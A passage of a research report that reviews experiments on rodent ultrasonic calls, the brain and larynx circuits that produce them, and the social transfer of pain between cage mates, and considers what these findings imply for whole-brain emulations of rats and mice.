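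The cat fur also suppressed 50-kHz calls. These recovered faster in trios, which the researchers attribute to social buffering. If the trios were less afraid and still made more 22-kHz calls per rat, those calls would be hard to explain as a simple expression of fear, and the case for communication would be stronger. But rats make 50-kHz calls to one another in ordinary social contact, so three rats had more reason than one to resume them. The researchers also suggest that the 22-kHz calls are altruistic. To establish that, they would need to show that the calls help the listeners and disadvantage the caller, and counting calls can't show either.

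### Male mice in company

In *Evidence for an audience effect in mice*, Seagraves, Arthur and Egnor (2016) studied males responding to the smell of a female. They recorded each male alone for six minutes and then with another male, or in the reverse order. To deal with the problem of counting calls from two animals, they tested whether the pair made more calls together than the two males' solo totals combined.

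Without female odour, the males called little and company made no difference. When the researchers added a female's urine, pairs called more than expected from the two males' separate totals. Their calls were also longer, lower in pitch on average and more complex. Company amplified a response that the odour had started.

Seagraves and colleagues then tested what the males were responding to. Another male's urine, his body odour and recordings of male calls each failed to increase the number of calls. An anaesthetised male did not increase the number either, but his presence made the calls longer and more complex. How much a mouse calls may therefore depend on whether its companion is awake.

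Calling the second male an "audience" may be misleading. The pairs called mostly when they were close together, often while one male had his nose near the other's rear, and did little of their calling near the female's urine. The second male may have been a listener or just something else to investigate and call at. Either way, the experiment meets the usual definition of an audience effect.

Whether the other male is familiar may matter too. *What matters to a mouse?* reports that the odour of an unfamiliar male, but not of a familiar one, made male mice use a smaller proportion of one call type associated with mating.

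These results provide little evidence about fear or pain. According to the review of female rodents' behaviour, mice make nothing like the 22-kHz cries that rats make in similar encounters with predators. *Beyond the three-chamber test* gives meetings between mice as examples of when adults make ultrasonic calls, including meetings in which one mouse is anaesthetised or restrained.

### Pups that call because they are alone

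Young rodents, by contrast, call because they are alone. *Ultrasonic vocalizations as a tool for research on emotion and motivation* describes the isolation calls that mouse pups make in their first two weeks when they are away from their mother and littermates. Rat pups make similar calls, usually at around 40 kHz. In 1956, biologists gave the mouse calls a German name meaning "whistles of loneliness", but researchers still dispute whether the calls express a bad feeling.

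A pup's isolation calls are signals to its mother, who can follow them to the pup, but she doesn't have to be there when the calling starts. Natural selection can therefore produce a call that needs a listener to be useful but that an animal can make with no listener nearby.

Wöhr and Schwarting (2007), in *Ultrasonic Communication in Rats*, report that adult rats make 50-kHz calls after being separated from a cage mate, and that the cage mate left behind makes them too. They also found that other rats approach recordings of 50-kHz calls, so these calls may help separated rats find each other.

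### Why the rat experiments disagree

The kind of threat is probably the most promising explanation. A rat that has seen a cat can warn companions that haven't, whereas a call does nothing to stop a shock from the floor. But a rat shocked beside a companion might have reason to warn it that the place is dangerous.

It could also be that shocks alone cause so much calling that company can add little. Most of the rats that Olszyński and colleagues shocked ten times made long 22-kHz calls. Predator odours are much weaker triggers. Fendt, Brosch and colleagues (2018), in *Predator odour but not TMT induces 22-kHz ultrasonic vocalizations in rats*, exposed rats to fox urine, lion urine and TMT, a synthetic predator odour. All three made the rats defensive, but only a few rats called, and only in response to urine. Company could plausibly make more such rats call. An experiment with weaker shocks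 would help to separate these explanations. If the stronger shocks left little room for an increase, company should increase calling when the shocks are weak enough that many lone rats stay silent.

The other differences between the experiments explain less:

- **Burrow or open arena.** A burrow might encourage rats to call from safety, but the cat-fur experiment used the same chamber and hiding box for lone rats and groups.
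- **Sex.** Females may have made many of the calls in the 1991 groups. They can't explain the cat-fur result, because all of those rats were male.
- **Familiarity.** The rats in both predator experiments had familiar companions, and a rat may be readier to warn a cage mate than a stranger. Familiar company isn't enough to make a rat call, though. In *Dominance status predicts social fear transmission in laboratory rats*, most rats made no 22-kHz calls during a session in which one rat could learn fear from another.

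A listener's past experience of shock may affect how a pair of rats calls. Karwicka, Wiatrowska and colleagues (2021), in *Relaying Aversive Ultrasonic Alarm Calls Depends on Previous Experience*, gave ten foot shocks to one rat while its cage mate watched through a perforated screen. Some of the watching rats had received three one-second shocks in a different room three days earlier. When a sound preceded each shock, the two rats often made 22-kHz calls at the same time if the observer had been shocked before. If it hadn't, their overlapping calls were more often a mixture of 22-kHz and 50-kHz calls.

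Karwicka and colleagues suggest that the experienced observers came to share the other rat's distress and that the inexperienced ones may have been soothing it. These interpretations are tentative because there were only four pairs in each group, and the experiment can't show whether company increases calling because it didn't test lone rats. It does suggest that the number of companions isn't all that matters, since a companion's effect can depend on something that happened to it for three seconds earlier in the week. *Social Transmission of Fear in Rats* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2010) reports a similar difference in listeners, which froze beside a frightened rat only if they had been through something unpleasant themselves.

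A rat's experience of its own calling might also matter. A rat that calls during a shock hears itself and may come to associate the sound with being afraid. Even a lone rat has this experience after the first shock or two of fear conditioning, so the procedure could obscure a difference between lone and accompanied rats that would be clear when they first meet a cat. This is speculation, since none of these experiments varied how much the rats had called before.

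### What an emulation inherits from its donor

None of these researchers discuss emulation, so I am extrapolating from their animals. An emulation scanned from an adult rat would start with a brain already changed by months of living with other rats. Learning changes the strength of the connections between neurons, and a good emulation has to copy those strengths. A map of only which neurons connect would miss much of what the rat had learned. The emulated rat should then remember its cage mates as well as the donor did, and react to their absence.

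So an adult emulation run alone would be more like a rat just taken from its home cage than one that had never met another rat. If the laboratory repeatedly restarted it from the same scan, it would go through the same separation each time. It might make many 50-kHz contact calls in the first few minutes, which an observer could mistake for a sign that it liked its simulated surroundings.

The donor's history would also affect how its emulation responds to threats. If Karwicka and colleagues' three shocks changed how a rat called three days later, three shocks before a scan could change how every copy of that rat called. Seagraves and colleagues housed their male mice alone for at least a week before testing and made sure each had already met a female. An emulation of a male that had never met a female might respond differently to the simulated smell of one.

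Housing could also affect whether a rat calls. Scott and Bilkey (2025), in *Individually ventilated cages severately attenuate inter-cage ultrasonic vocalizations in rats*, found that rats' calls carry between open cages but hardly at all between individually ventilated ones. A living rat alone in an open cage may therefore seem to call to nobody when rats in nearby cages can hear it. If that rat becomes a donor, it may have heard its neighbours all its life, but its emulation will have none unless a programmer adds them.

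The table gives the sounds to expect from a lone emulation, assuming it copies its donor accurately and has a simulated body that can call.

| Emulated animal, run alone | Likely ultrasonic calls |
|---|---|
| Adult rat, soon after the start | 50-kHz contact calls |
| Adult rat expecting foot shocks | 22-kHz calls, about as many as in company |
| Adult rat that meets a cat | Few or no 22-kHz calls |
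| Adult male mouse, no female odour | Few |
| Adult male mouse, female odour | More, though fewer than beside an awake male |
| Rat or mouse pup | Isolation calls |

If a simulated adult rat met a cat alone and stayed silent, its silence would be little evidence of whether it was afraid, because the rats tested alone in 1991 were silent too. Testing it with a companion would be more informative. This could also settle the question that the cat-fur experiment leaves open, since the computer would record which simulated animal made each call.

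Very little of this evidence concerns pain. Cats and cat fur frighten rats without hurting them, and the male mice were responding to a female's scent. Foot shocks hurt, but the calls that follow may express fear of the next shock more than pain. Yu and colleagues recorded injured rats alone and in pairs, but couldn't tell which rat in a pair was calling. The most direct evidence that pain can produce calls without a listener comes from Kurejova and colleagues, whose mice called more after nerve injury or with bone cancer even though each was alone in the recording chamber. If those calls reflected pain, an emulated mouse should also be able to make them when alone. Nobody has repeated the experiment with a companion present to see whether the mice would call more or less.

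## What would an emulation need in order to call and to hear?

An emulated rat could be in severe pain and still have no way to make a sound. In a living rodent, a call starts in brain regions that respond to the animal's situation, passes through a gate in the midbrain, and reaches neurons in the hindbrain that fit it between breaths. A jet of air hitting a wall inside the larynx then produces the sound. An animal that loses the gate, the hindbrain neurons or the larynx falls silent, and some kinds of damage make it call for no reason.

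Most of the experiments on this route used mice, and most of those studied courtship, because male mice readily sing to females. We know less about the 22-kHz calls of rats. None of these researchers discuss emulation, so the conclusions about emulated animals are my own inferences.

### From the forebrain to the midbrain gate

The periaqueductal gray (PAG), a region in the core of the midbrain, controls whether a mammal calls at all. *A Specialized Neural Circuit Gates Social Vocalizations in the Mouse* (Tschida, Michael and colleagues, 2019) labelled the PAG neurons that become active when male mice sing. When the researchers silenced these neurons, males could not make ultrasonic calls and were worse at attracting females. Activating the neurons made mice call even with no trace of a female nearby.

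Cornell University's *Mouse social calls and distress calls are linked to different neurons* (2024) describes a later experiment from Tschida's laboratory, in which mice of both sexes lost the same PAG neurons. They courted and socialised in silence but still squeaked after a mild foot shock. According to the review *Hidden in plain sound*, separate groups of PAG neurons trigger squeaks and ultrasonic calls. An emulated mouse could therefore squeak normally when pinched but be unable to make the ultrasonic calls that Kurejova and colleagues recorded from mice with bone cancer, so a laboratory would need to test both.

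Other brain regions can start or suppress calls through the PAG. In *Circuit and synaptic organization of forebrain-to-midbrain pathways that promote and suppress vocalization*, Michael, Goffinet and colleagues (2020) made mice call by activating neurons that run to the PAG from the preoptic area, part of the hypothalamus. Activating a different set of neurons, at the edge of the central amygdala, briefly stopped the calls. In *Nested circuits mediate the decision to vocalize*, Xiao, Michael and colleagues (2023) found that signs of a predator activate these amygdala neurons. A mouse emulation with a poor model of the amygdala might therefore keep calling when a predator is near.

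The cortex seems to adjust calling more than produce it. In *Cortical circuits modulate mouse social vocalizations*, Gan-Or and London (2023) triggered ultrasonic calls in mice by stimulating part of the anterior cingulate cortex, and reduced calling by suppressing the same area. But *Of Mice, Birds, and Men* reports that mice still sing after damage to the part of the motor cortex that connects to the larynx, although their pitch becomes more variable, like a young mouse's. The two large-scale rodent models built so far are little help here because neither includes the midbrain or hindbrain.

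Brudzynski's theory is that acetylcholine starts a rat's 22-kHz calls and dopamine starts its 50-kHz calls. If he is right, an emulated rat with perfect wiring but no working neuromodulators might be unable to start either kind of call.

### Fitting a call between breaths

The PAG sends its signals to the nucleus retroambiguus, a small region of the hindbrain. In *Brainstem control of vocalization and its coordination with respiration* (2024), Park, Choi and colleagues labelled the retroambiguus neurons that were active while male mice sang. In six mice, they made these neurons produce a toxin that stopped them from passing signals on.

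All six became mute with females. They also made no sound when the researchers pinched their tails or shocked their feet, whereas control mice squeaked. The mute mice still tried to escape the shocks, so the toxin had not stopped them from detecting something painful. Blocking neurons that drive the larynx is very unlikely to have removed the pain itself. An emulated mouse without these neurons should be just as quiet, however much pain it was in.

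A small scanning error could leave an emulated mouse unable to call. Veerakumar, Head and Krasnow (2023), in *A brainstem circuit for phonation and volume control in mice*, found that mice need a group of only about 160 neurons in the same region to vocalise. A scan could miss all 160 and still look almost perfect by any overall measure of accuracy, because the brain has 70 million neurons.

Park and colleagues also made the hindbrain neurons respond to light. A flash lasting a tenth of a second produced a single ultrasonic call about 39 milliseconds after the flash began, and longer flashes produced longer calls. Two seconds of continuous light produced a string of calls with ordinary breaths in between. The breaths interrupted the calls because the preBötzinger complex, which generates the rhythm of breathing in, inhibits the calling neurons.

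The researchers then weakened the inhibitory connections onto the calling neurons. When they stimulated the PAG in these mice, the animals took shallower breaths and sometimes wheezed while breathing in. The mice also made spontaneous ultrasonic calls when alone, about one every two seconds, which normal male mice almost never do. An emulation with the right connections but too little inhibition might therefore call constantly when nothing was wrong. Wheezing would be a useful warning sign of this, because a healthy mouse calls only while breathing out.

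Activating the neurons with light never produced a squeak, even though silencing them had abolished squeaks. In *Production of Mouse Ultrasonic Vocalizations and Distress Calls*, Ziobro, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared the neurons active after mice made ultrasonic calls with those active after females squeaked at courting males. Their results suggest that the region contains some neurons for squeaks, some for ultrasonic calls and some needed for both, which could explain why the light produced no squeaks. They also describe an experiment in which slow stimulation of one type of neuron there produced squeak-like sounds and fast stimulation produced ultrasound. An emulation whose simplified neurons fired at the wrong rate might therefore produce the wrong kind of call.

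Much of this probably applies to rats too. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which electrical stimulation of the PAG made anaesthetised rats vocalise, and damage to the nucleus retroambiguus suppressed the sounds. The same was true of cats with surgically disconnected forebrains. A laboratory could use this method to check whether an emulated rat can call, but an anaesthetised rat presumably feels nothing, so a call produced this way would not be evidence of pain.

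### An air jet in the larynx

Mice and rats squeak by vibrating their vocal folds, much as people do when they speak, but their ultrasonic calls are whistles. *Ultrasonic Vocalizations Emission across Development in Rats* describes experiments from the early 1970s in which breathing a light gas changed the pitch of a rat's ultrasonic calls but not of its audible ones. The gas changes how air moves and how fast sound travels, which affects a whistle far more than a vibrating fold. Cutting the nerves to the larynx muscles stops ultrasonic calls, according to *Laryngeal airway reconstruction*.

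In 2016, Mahrt and colleagues proposed that mice whistle by directing a jet of air at the inner wall of the larynx. Håkansson, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aerodynamics and motor control of ultrasonic vocalizations for social communication*, tested this by blowing air through the larynges of ten dead rats. All ten larynges whistled when the vocal folds were pressed together so that air could escape only through a small gap behind them, but only one whistled when the folds were apart.

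*Laryngeal airway reconstruction* had proposed instead that the air strikes a ridge beside a small pouch in the larynx. Håkansson and colleagues filled the pouch with an aluminium ball, which also blocked the ridge. Six of seven rat larynges and all six mouse larynges still whistled, which is strong evidence against that proposal.

The whistle depends on feedback. Small disturbances travel along the jet to the wall, where they produce sound waves that travel back and create new disturbances at regular intervals. The resulting pitch is

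f = n × u / x

where u is the speed of the jet, x is the distance it travels to the wall, and n is a whole number that identifies one of several stable whistles. In a computer simulation of one rat's larynx, the jet moved at 36.5 metres a second and travelled 0.76 millimetres. With n = 1, this gives about 48 kHz, well within the 50-kHz band.

An emulated environment could use this formula instead of simulating the air. Håkansson and colleagues built a model in which lung pressure sets the speed of the jet and the cricothyroid muscle changes the distance to the wall. The model reproduced several types of 22-kHz and 50-kHz call. However, it starts from muscle activity, so an emulation would also have to connect the firing of motor neurons to the action of the muscles, which the researchers say will require more complex models.

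The larynx also has to be the right size. Shortening the jet by 20 per cent raises the pitch by 25 per cent if nothing else changes, which moves a 30-kHz call to 37.5 kHz, from the band associated with distress to the one associated with play. A laboratory that scanned only the brain and gave the emulation a standard larynx could misread its calls, even if the brain model were perfect.

The table gives the effects of removing or damaging each part in living mice.

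| Part | Ultrasonic calls | Squeaks when hurt |
|---|---|---|
| PAG neurons for ultrasonic calls | None | Normal |
| Calling neurons in the hindbrain | None | None |
| Inhibition of those neurons | Made when alone, with wheezing | Not tested |
| Nerves to the larynx | None | Not reported |

### Reading the command without a voice

An observer may not need sound to detect a call. Researchers can remove a clawed frog's brain, keep it alive in a dish and record from the cut nerve that drove its larynx. When they add serotonin, the nerve fires in the rhythm of the male's advertisement call, as the review *Convergent and divergent neural circuit architectures that support acoustic communication* describes. Biologists call this fictive calling because the brain sends the commands for a call without producing any sound.

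The recordings are detailed enough to compare with real calls. *Two conserved vocal central pattern generators* covers males of five species of clawed frog, whose calls consist of rapid clicks. One species produces about 143 clicks a second, another produces about 32, and a third alternates between a fast and a slow rate. Isolated brains from all five species produced fictive calls that resembled the living frogs' calls. The pattern must therefore be stored in the brain, which can produce it without a larynx and without hearing any sound.

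The same method should be easier with an emulation because it needs no electrodes. It could help to explain why the injured rat at the start of this report was silent, which listening alone can't do. If the motor neurons for the larynx and for breathing out fire together in the pattern of a call, the rat is trying to call and the fault is in its simulated body. If the PAG gate is active but the motor neurons aren't, the problem is probably in the hindbrain. If neurons that promote calling are active while neurons in the amygdala suppress it, the rat may be holding back a call.

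Reading the command would also show which animal called. Researchers long assumed that only male mice call during courtship. According to *What do mammals have to say about the neurobiology of acoustic communication?*, they had to be able to locate the source of each sound before they discovered that females call too.

The frog precedent has limits. The brains called because researchers added a chemical, so the recordings show that a frog's brain can produce calls, but not that the frog would have called. Clawed frogs also call without using their breath, whereas rodents have to coordinate calling with breathing. A rodent's hindbrain generates the breathing rhythm, so an emulated brain could produce it without a body, but it would lack the signals that real lungs send back. Park and colleagues, citing earlier work on cats, suggest that these signals may help an animal switch from breathing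 in to calling.

Reading only the motor command also leaves out whatever the larynx adds. Rodent calls often jump suddenly from one pitch to another, and researchers use these jumps to classify them. Håkansson and colleagues note that the jumps don't match changes in muscle activity or air pressure. They suggest that the whistle switches between stable states, which would correspond to a change in n in the formula. The activity of motor neurons alone might therefore not reveal these jumps.

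An animal without a voice also doesn't hear itself. Hearing itself probably isn't necessary for calling, since mouse pups call from birth although they are born deaf, as Capas-Peneda, Saavedra Torres and colleagues (2022) note in *From Mating to Milk Access*. Some of the brain activity that accompanies calling doesn't require hearing either. In *The mouse posterior insular cortex encodes expressive and receptive aspects*, Pomberger, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) found that neurons in the insula, a region of cortex, became more active just before a mouse called, and that neurons there were active during calling even in mice deaf from birth. But a rat that never heard its own alarm calls could not learn to associate them with fear.

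Finally, if an emulated animal's call makes no sound, no other animal can respond to it. A programmer could get round this by calculating the sound from the motor commands and stimulating the auditory nerve of a second emulated animal to match. *The Medullary Audio–Vocal Network in the Toad Bombina orientalis* (Huggenberger and Walkowiak, 2025) provides a partial precedent. It describes isolated toad brains in which stimulating the auditory nerve reliably produces the motor pattern of a call.

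### Computing ultrasound

If the emulated environment produces sound, its audio settings could remove the calls. A computer stores sound as a series of pressure values, called samples. It needs more than two samples for each cycle of a tone, so it can represent only frequencies below half the sampling rate.

Much ordinary audio software uses 48,000 samples a second, which is enough for people but can't represent sound at or above 24 kHz. This rate can capture the 22-kHz call at its typical pitch, but it misses everything from 24 to 32 kHz, more than half of these calls' band. It also misses every 50-kHz call, because the lowest are at about 32 kHz. A 70-kHz call needs more than 140,000 samples a second. Håkansson and colleagues put the top of the rat's range at 96 kHz, which needs more than 192,000, and some mouse calls go above 100 kHz. Ziobro and colleagues recorded their mice at 250,000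 samples a second.

If a program samples a tone that is too high for its sampling rate without filtering it out first, the tone reappears at a lower pitch, which is worse than losing it. At 48,000 samples a second, a 50-kHz call would appear at 2 kHz, where it might pass for part of a squeak. A 70-kHz call would appear at 22 kHz (70 minus 48), the pitch of a rat's alarm call, so an observer or a listening emulated rat could mistake play for alarm.

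The brain and the simulated body also have to exchange information often enough for the shortest calls. In Eon's fly, they do so every 15 milliseconds, but the shortest 50-kHz calls last about 10 milliseconds, so a call could begin and end between two exchanges.

A programmer could avoid sampling by passing on a description of each call, such as its pitch, length and loudness from moment to moment. This would need far less data and suit a formula like Håkansson's. The description would have to be detailed, though, because mice can hear fine differences. Neilans, Holfoth and colleagues (2014), in *Discrimination of Ultrasonic Vocalizations by CBA/CaJ Mice*, trained mice to tell different calls apart, and to tell a call from an altered version of itself. The mice succeeded at both, though they did worse when the sounds were more alike. The same test would show whether an emulated mouse hears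 as well as a living one.

### Hearing a call

The listener needs a simulated inner ear that responds to ultrasound. An emulated rat with a model of the human ear would not hear most of its companion's calls, so it would seem indifferent to the companion's distress.

An animal's response to a call depends on more than its hearing. Pomberger and colleagues found that the response of a mouse's insula to calls depended strongly on the social situation. Brudzynski reports that rats' approach to recorded 50-kHz calls depends on their earlier social experience and is stronger in females and young rats. An emulated rat that approached the calls could evidently hear them. One that did not approach might be deaf, or might be a copy of a rat that would have ignored them, so it would make sense to test the donor's response before scanning it.

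All sounds weaken as they spread, but air also absorbs high-pitched sounds more than low ones, so a 50-kHz call fades faster with distance than a 22-kHz call, and both fade faster than a squeak. Zheng (2025), in *Vocal repertoire expansion in singing mice*, reports that singing mice from Central America make ultrasonic calls at close range and songs at long range, and that both are whistles controlled by the PAG. Neuroscience News' *Singing Mice Reveal How Brains Evolved for Vocal Speech* adds that the songs are loud and low enough for people to hear, while the ultrasonic calls are soft.

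Air absorption makes little difference within a single cage, but it matters if a laboratory simulates a whole room of animals. The cage walls matter then too, as Scott and Bilkey found that they could block nearly all ultrasound between neighbouring rats. If the program delivered every call at full strength, an emulated rat would hear an alarm call from across the room as though the caller were beside it.

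## How does one animal's pain change its cage mate?

An uninjured mouse that spends an hour with an injured cage mate becomes more sensitive to touch and heat for several hours. Several laboratories have found this social transfer of pain in mice, and there is weaker evidence for it in rats. Deaf mice also seem to respond to a cage mate's pain, so the effect probably doesn't depend on calls.

To measure the transfer, researchers usually press von Frey filaments, plastic fibres of increasing stiffness, against the sole of the untreated bystander's hind paw until it pulls the paw away. The force needed is its withdrawal threshold. They measure the threshold before and after the bystander spends time with an injured demonstrator, and a drop means the bystander has become more sensitive. Other bystanders spend the same time with an uninjured partner, because handling and company alone might change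 a mouse's threshold.

### Mice that writhe together

Research on the effect in mice grew out of routine pain tests in a laboratory at McGill University where Langford had worked. The results depended on the order in which researchers tested the mice from a cage, which suggested that the mice were affecting one another, as Langford explains in her thesis, *Social Modulation and Communication of Pain in the Laboratory Mouse* (2009).

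Langford, Crager and colleagues (2006) tested whether a mouse's pain changes its cage mate's in *Social Modulation of Pain as Evidence for Empathy in Mice*. They used dilute acetic acid, which makes a mouse writhe when injected into the abdomen. They watched mice in transparent cylinders, either alone or in same-sex pairs, and injected one or both members of each pair. Injected mice writhed more beside an injected cage mate than alone, but not beside an injected stranger. The effect appeared only after the mice had lived together for two to three weeks, whether or not they were related.

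Cage mates also tended to writhe at the same moments. If two mice each writhed in 30 per cent of the observations and ignored each other, they would both writhe in about 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3). Real pairs writhed together more often than expected from this calculation, and the excess was larger for cage mates than for strangers. Some excess might arise without any influence between the mice, because the acid makes every mouse writhe more in some minutes than in others. But an opaque barrier between cage mates removed the excess, and a barrier can't change the timing of the acid's effects.

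The researchers then blocked the senses one at a time, with 10 to 36 mice per group. They used barriers to stop the mice from seeing or touching each other, destroyed the lining of the nose in some mice, and tested others that were deaf. Only the opaque barrier significantly abolished the extra writhing. This doesn't rule out a role for smell, because destroying the nasal lining spared the vomeronasal organ, which detects pheromones, and the mice probably recognised their cage mates by smell.

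In these tests the mice that writhed more were already in pain themselves. A further test was closer to social transfer as this report defines it, because only one mouse in each pair was injected with acid. The researchers aimed a hot beam at both mice's hind paws before the injection and every five minutes for half an hour afterwards. Each group had 28 to 31 mice. The uninjected cage mates began to pull their paws away sooner, and the change was about as large as in the injected mice. Uninjected strangers were unaffected. The more one mouse writhed, the sooner its partner withdrew its paws (a correlation of −0.40, which accounts for about 16 per cent of the variation). The bystanders can't simply have been copying what they saw, because lifting a paw from a hot beam isn't writhing.

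A cage mate can also reduce a mouse's pain behaviour. When Langford and colleagues injected the paws of paired cage mates with formalin, mice given a 5 per cent solution licked their paws less beside a cage mate given 1 per cent than beside one also given 5 per cent. Mice given 1 per cent licked slightly more beside a cage mate given 5 per cent. In *Low empathy-like behaviour in male mice associates with impaired sociability*, mice given a very weak dose licked about four times as long when they could see a mouse given a stronger one. However, the statistics imply that the comparison group had only five mice, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

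In *A Trouble Shared Is a Trouble Halved*, mice injected with formalin reacted less when their partner had been injected too than when it hadn't. Langford's similar experiment found more pain behaviour when both mice were injured, and it isn't clear why the results differ. A mouse in pain may be distracted, alarmed or comforted by another mouse in pain, and any of these could affect how much it licks or writhes. An uninjured bystander's behaviour is easier to interpret because the bystander has no pain of its own.

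### An hour with an inflamed cage mate

Monique Smith discovered social transfer independently while studying alcohol withdrawal as a graduate student. Mice in withdrawal are unusually sensitive to pain, but her control mice, which had drunk only water, were sensitive too. According to *I Feel Your Pain* (Sukel, 2021), she first thought she had given them alcohol by mistake. *Social transfer of pain in mice* (Smith, Hostetler and colleagues, 2016) later showed that bystanders can become hypersensitive just by living in the same room as mice in pain, and that smells from soiled bedding can be enough.

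A faster version of the experiment made it possible to study the cage mate's brain. In *Anterior cingulate inputs to nucleus accumbens control the social transfer of pain* (2021), Smith, Asada and Malenka injected one hind paw of a mouse with complete Freund's adjuvant, which inflames the paw for days, and left the mouse with a cage mate for an hour. Sukel reports that the cage mate then withdrew both hind paws from lighter touches than before, for about four hours. It was also more sensitive when the researchers dipped its tail in hot water, and it preferred a floor at room temperature to a warm one, as the injected mice did. The injected mouse had only one sore paw, so the sensitivity in both of the cage mate's hind paws suggests that the change began in the cage mate's brain.

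The researchers found many active neurons in two regions of the bystanders' brains. One was the anterior cingulate cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain, which is active both when people are in pain and when they watch others in pain. The other was the nucleus accumbens, which is involved in motivation. Both regions had more active neurons in bystanders than in the injured mice.

Next, the team made neurons in the cingulate cortex respond to light so they could switch the cells on or off during the hour of contact. When they silenced these neurons, bystanders did not become sensitive to touch. Silencing only the connections from the cingulate cortex to the nucleus accumbens also impaired the transfer of sensitivity. Neither procedure changed the sensitivity of the injured mice, so the pathway seems to matter for acquiring another mouse's sensitivity and not for pain in general.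 Stimulating the same connections made the bystanders' hyperalgesia last for days.

Fear spread through a different brain pathway. Bystanders froze when they watched another mouse receive foot shocks, and froze again when they returned to the same place a day later. Silencing the path to the nucleus accumbens did not affect this freezing, although it had impaired the transfer of pain in the same animals. Fear transfer instead needed a path from the cingulate cortex to the basolateral amygdala. The transfer of pain is therefore probably not just a side effect of the transfer of fear.

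Relief from pain transferred too. The researchers inflamed a paw in every mouse and gave some of the mice morphine. Untreated mice that spent an hour with a treated partner became less sensitive themselves, and the effect again depended on the path from the cingulate cortex to the nucleus accumbens. Science News' *Mice may ‘catch’ each other’s pain — and pain relief* reports that sensitivity did not change in pairs where both mice were inflamed and neither had received morphine, so company alone can't explain the effect.

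The morphine result also suggests that bystanders respond to another mouse's pain, and not just to any smell of inflammation. A mouse given morphine still has an inflamed paw, so its partner must have responded to something that morphine changed. Pain is the obvious candidate, but morphine also affects how a mouse moves and might affect how it smells.

Other laboratories have since used similar methods. Rein, Jones and colleagues (2022) published instructions for the one-hour procedure in *Protocols for the social transfer of pain and analgesia in mice* and say it also works in rats.

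### Bystanders that don't change

About three in ten mice show no transfer of pain. In *Midbrain glutamatergic circuit mechanism of resilience to socially transferred allodynia*, Han, Ai and colleagues (2024) put 209 male bystanders with inflamed cage mates for an hour and found that the bystanders' withdrawal thresholds formed two clusters. They classed mice with thresholds of 0.41 (presumably grams of force) or lower as susceptible and the rest as resilient. Classifying the mice by whether their threshold had fallen to 75 per cent or less of its starting value gave the same result for 191 of them. In the susceptible mice, the sensitivity lasted at least six hours and was gone by the next day.

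The clustering method they used will divide almost any set of numbers into two groups, so the division isn't strong evidence of two kinds of mouse. Better evidence is that when the researchers retested 112 bystanders one or two weeks later, 101 of them (90 per cent) fell into the same group as before. By chance alone, only about 58 per cent would have done so. A second hour of contact didn't change the proportions, and females divided in much the same way.

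The resilient mice interacted with, groomed and licked their cage mates about as much as the susceptible mice did. But neurons that release glutamate in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain involved in reward, were more active in the resilient mice. When the researchers used a drug to activate these neurons before the contact, the share of resilient mice rose from 29 to 83 per cent. It fell back to 33 per cent when they repeated the test without the drug. Connections from these neurons to the nucleus accumbens helped resilience to develop, and connections to another region, the lateral habenula, helped to maintain it.

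A mouse's infancy can also affect how strongly it picks up a cage mate's pain. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Dysfunction of the paraventricular thalamus–prelimbic cortex circuit underlies maternal separation–induced deficits*, separated mouse pups from their mothers for six hours a day for a week, starting on the seventh day after birth. When the mice were adults, the researchers put them with cage mates that had received bee venom in a paw. Thirty minutes of contact, but not fifteen, lowered the pain thresholds of normally reared bystanders, and in a separate group of 12 the effect lasted at least four hours. The transfer was much weaker in the 15 mice that had been separated from their mothers, and it remained weaker than normal even with an hour of contact.

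The early separation didn't change the mice's sensitivity to touch or heat before the contact, nor did it change their anxiety or general sociability. But the separated mice had trouble telling which mice were in pain. In another test, normally reared mice spent more time sniffing an unfamiliar mouse injected with bee venom than an untreated one, especially in the first two minutes, while the separated mice showed no preference. Zhang and colleagues think this probably helps explain the weak transfer, because a bystander can hardly respond to pain it doesn't detect.

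They traced the problem to a path from the paraventricular thalamus, near the middle of the brain, to the prelimbic cortex, near the front. In normally reared mice, neurons in this part of the thalamus became more active when the bystander touched an injured cage mate than when it touched an uninjured one. Silencing neurons towards the back of the region blocked the transfer, but silencing those towards the front did not. Gentle touch that imitated social contact increased activity in the path and restored the transfer in separated mice.

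Genetic background also affects whether a cage mate changes a mouse's pain behaviour. *Altered nociceptive behavior and emotional contagion of pain in mouse models* compared a common laboratory strain with two kinds of mice used to study autism. Mice of the common strain showed more pain behaviour after a formalin injection when they were beside a familiar cage mate, but the other two kinds did not. Those two kinds also showed no preference for the company of a new mouse in a standard test of sociability.

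### Rats that live with a dying companion

Apart from the alcohol studies, the transfer experiments described so far lasted minutes or hours. Segelcke, Linnemann and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral Voluntary and Social Bioassays*, studied bystander rats that lived for over two weeks with a companion that had bone cancer. They injected live tumour cells into one of the companion's shin bones. The bystander had the same surgery but received heat-killed cells, so it developed no tumour. After 17 days, bystanders of both sexes had become more sensitive to touch. According to the paper's summary, females also became more sensitive to heat.

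This evidence is weaker than that from the mouse experiments. There were only four mixed pairs of each sex, with one bystander in each pair. The person testing the paws could not be blind to the groups, because a visible tumour or the way a rat held its leg often showed which animals had cancer. The bystanders had also had sham surgery, so the right comparison is with other sham-operated rats living together, and there were only eight of those of each sex. A rat with advancing cancer is also ill as well as in pain, and this design can't separate the effects of the two on its cage mate.

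The table compares the procedures.

| Experiment | Demonstrator | Time together | Change in uninjured or sham-operated bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langford and colleagues | Mouse, acid in abdomen | Up to 30 minutes | More sensitive to heat within the half-hour test |
| Smith and colleagues, 2021 | Mouse, inflamed paw | 1 hour | More sensitive to touch for about 4 hours; also to heat |
| Han and colleagues | Mouse, inflamed paw | 1 hour | About 70% more sensitive to touch, for at least 6 hours |
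| Zhang and colleagues | Mouse, bee venom in paw | 30 minutes | More sensitive to touch for at least 4 hours |
| Segelcke and colleagues | Rat, bone cancer | Over 2 weeks | More sensitive to touch on day 17 |

### How widespread is emotional contagion?

Social transfer of pain is one form of emotional contagion, in which one animal takes on some of another's emotional state. *Emotions spread like contagious diseases* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a meta-analysis of 124 rodent studies published over 80 years. The studies most often examined fear or anxiety, followed by pain. The meta-analysis combined 457 measurements and found contagion in both rats and mice, so the general phenomenon doesn't depend on one laboratory or procedure.

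In the pooled results, rats and mice responded to unfamiliar animals about as strongly as to familiar ones, whereas in the pain experiments Langford's mice responded only to cage mates. Contagion was weaker between rats that had known each other longer. Past experience of the same kind of threat nearly doubled the contagion of fear in rats but made no difference in mice.

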